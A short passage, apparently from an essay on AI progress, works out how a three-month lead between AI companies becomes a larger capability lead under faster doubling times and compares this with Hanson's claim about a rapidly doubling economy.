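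As progress accelerates, the same lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability. A company three months ahead has a time horizon about 1.35 times its rival's if horizons double every seven months, and about 1.8 times if they double every three and a half. Hanson made his claim about a period when the whole economy would double every month or faster, and rivals have so far kept up under much easier conditions.
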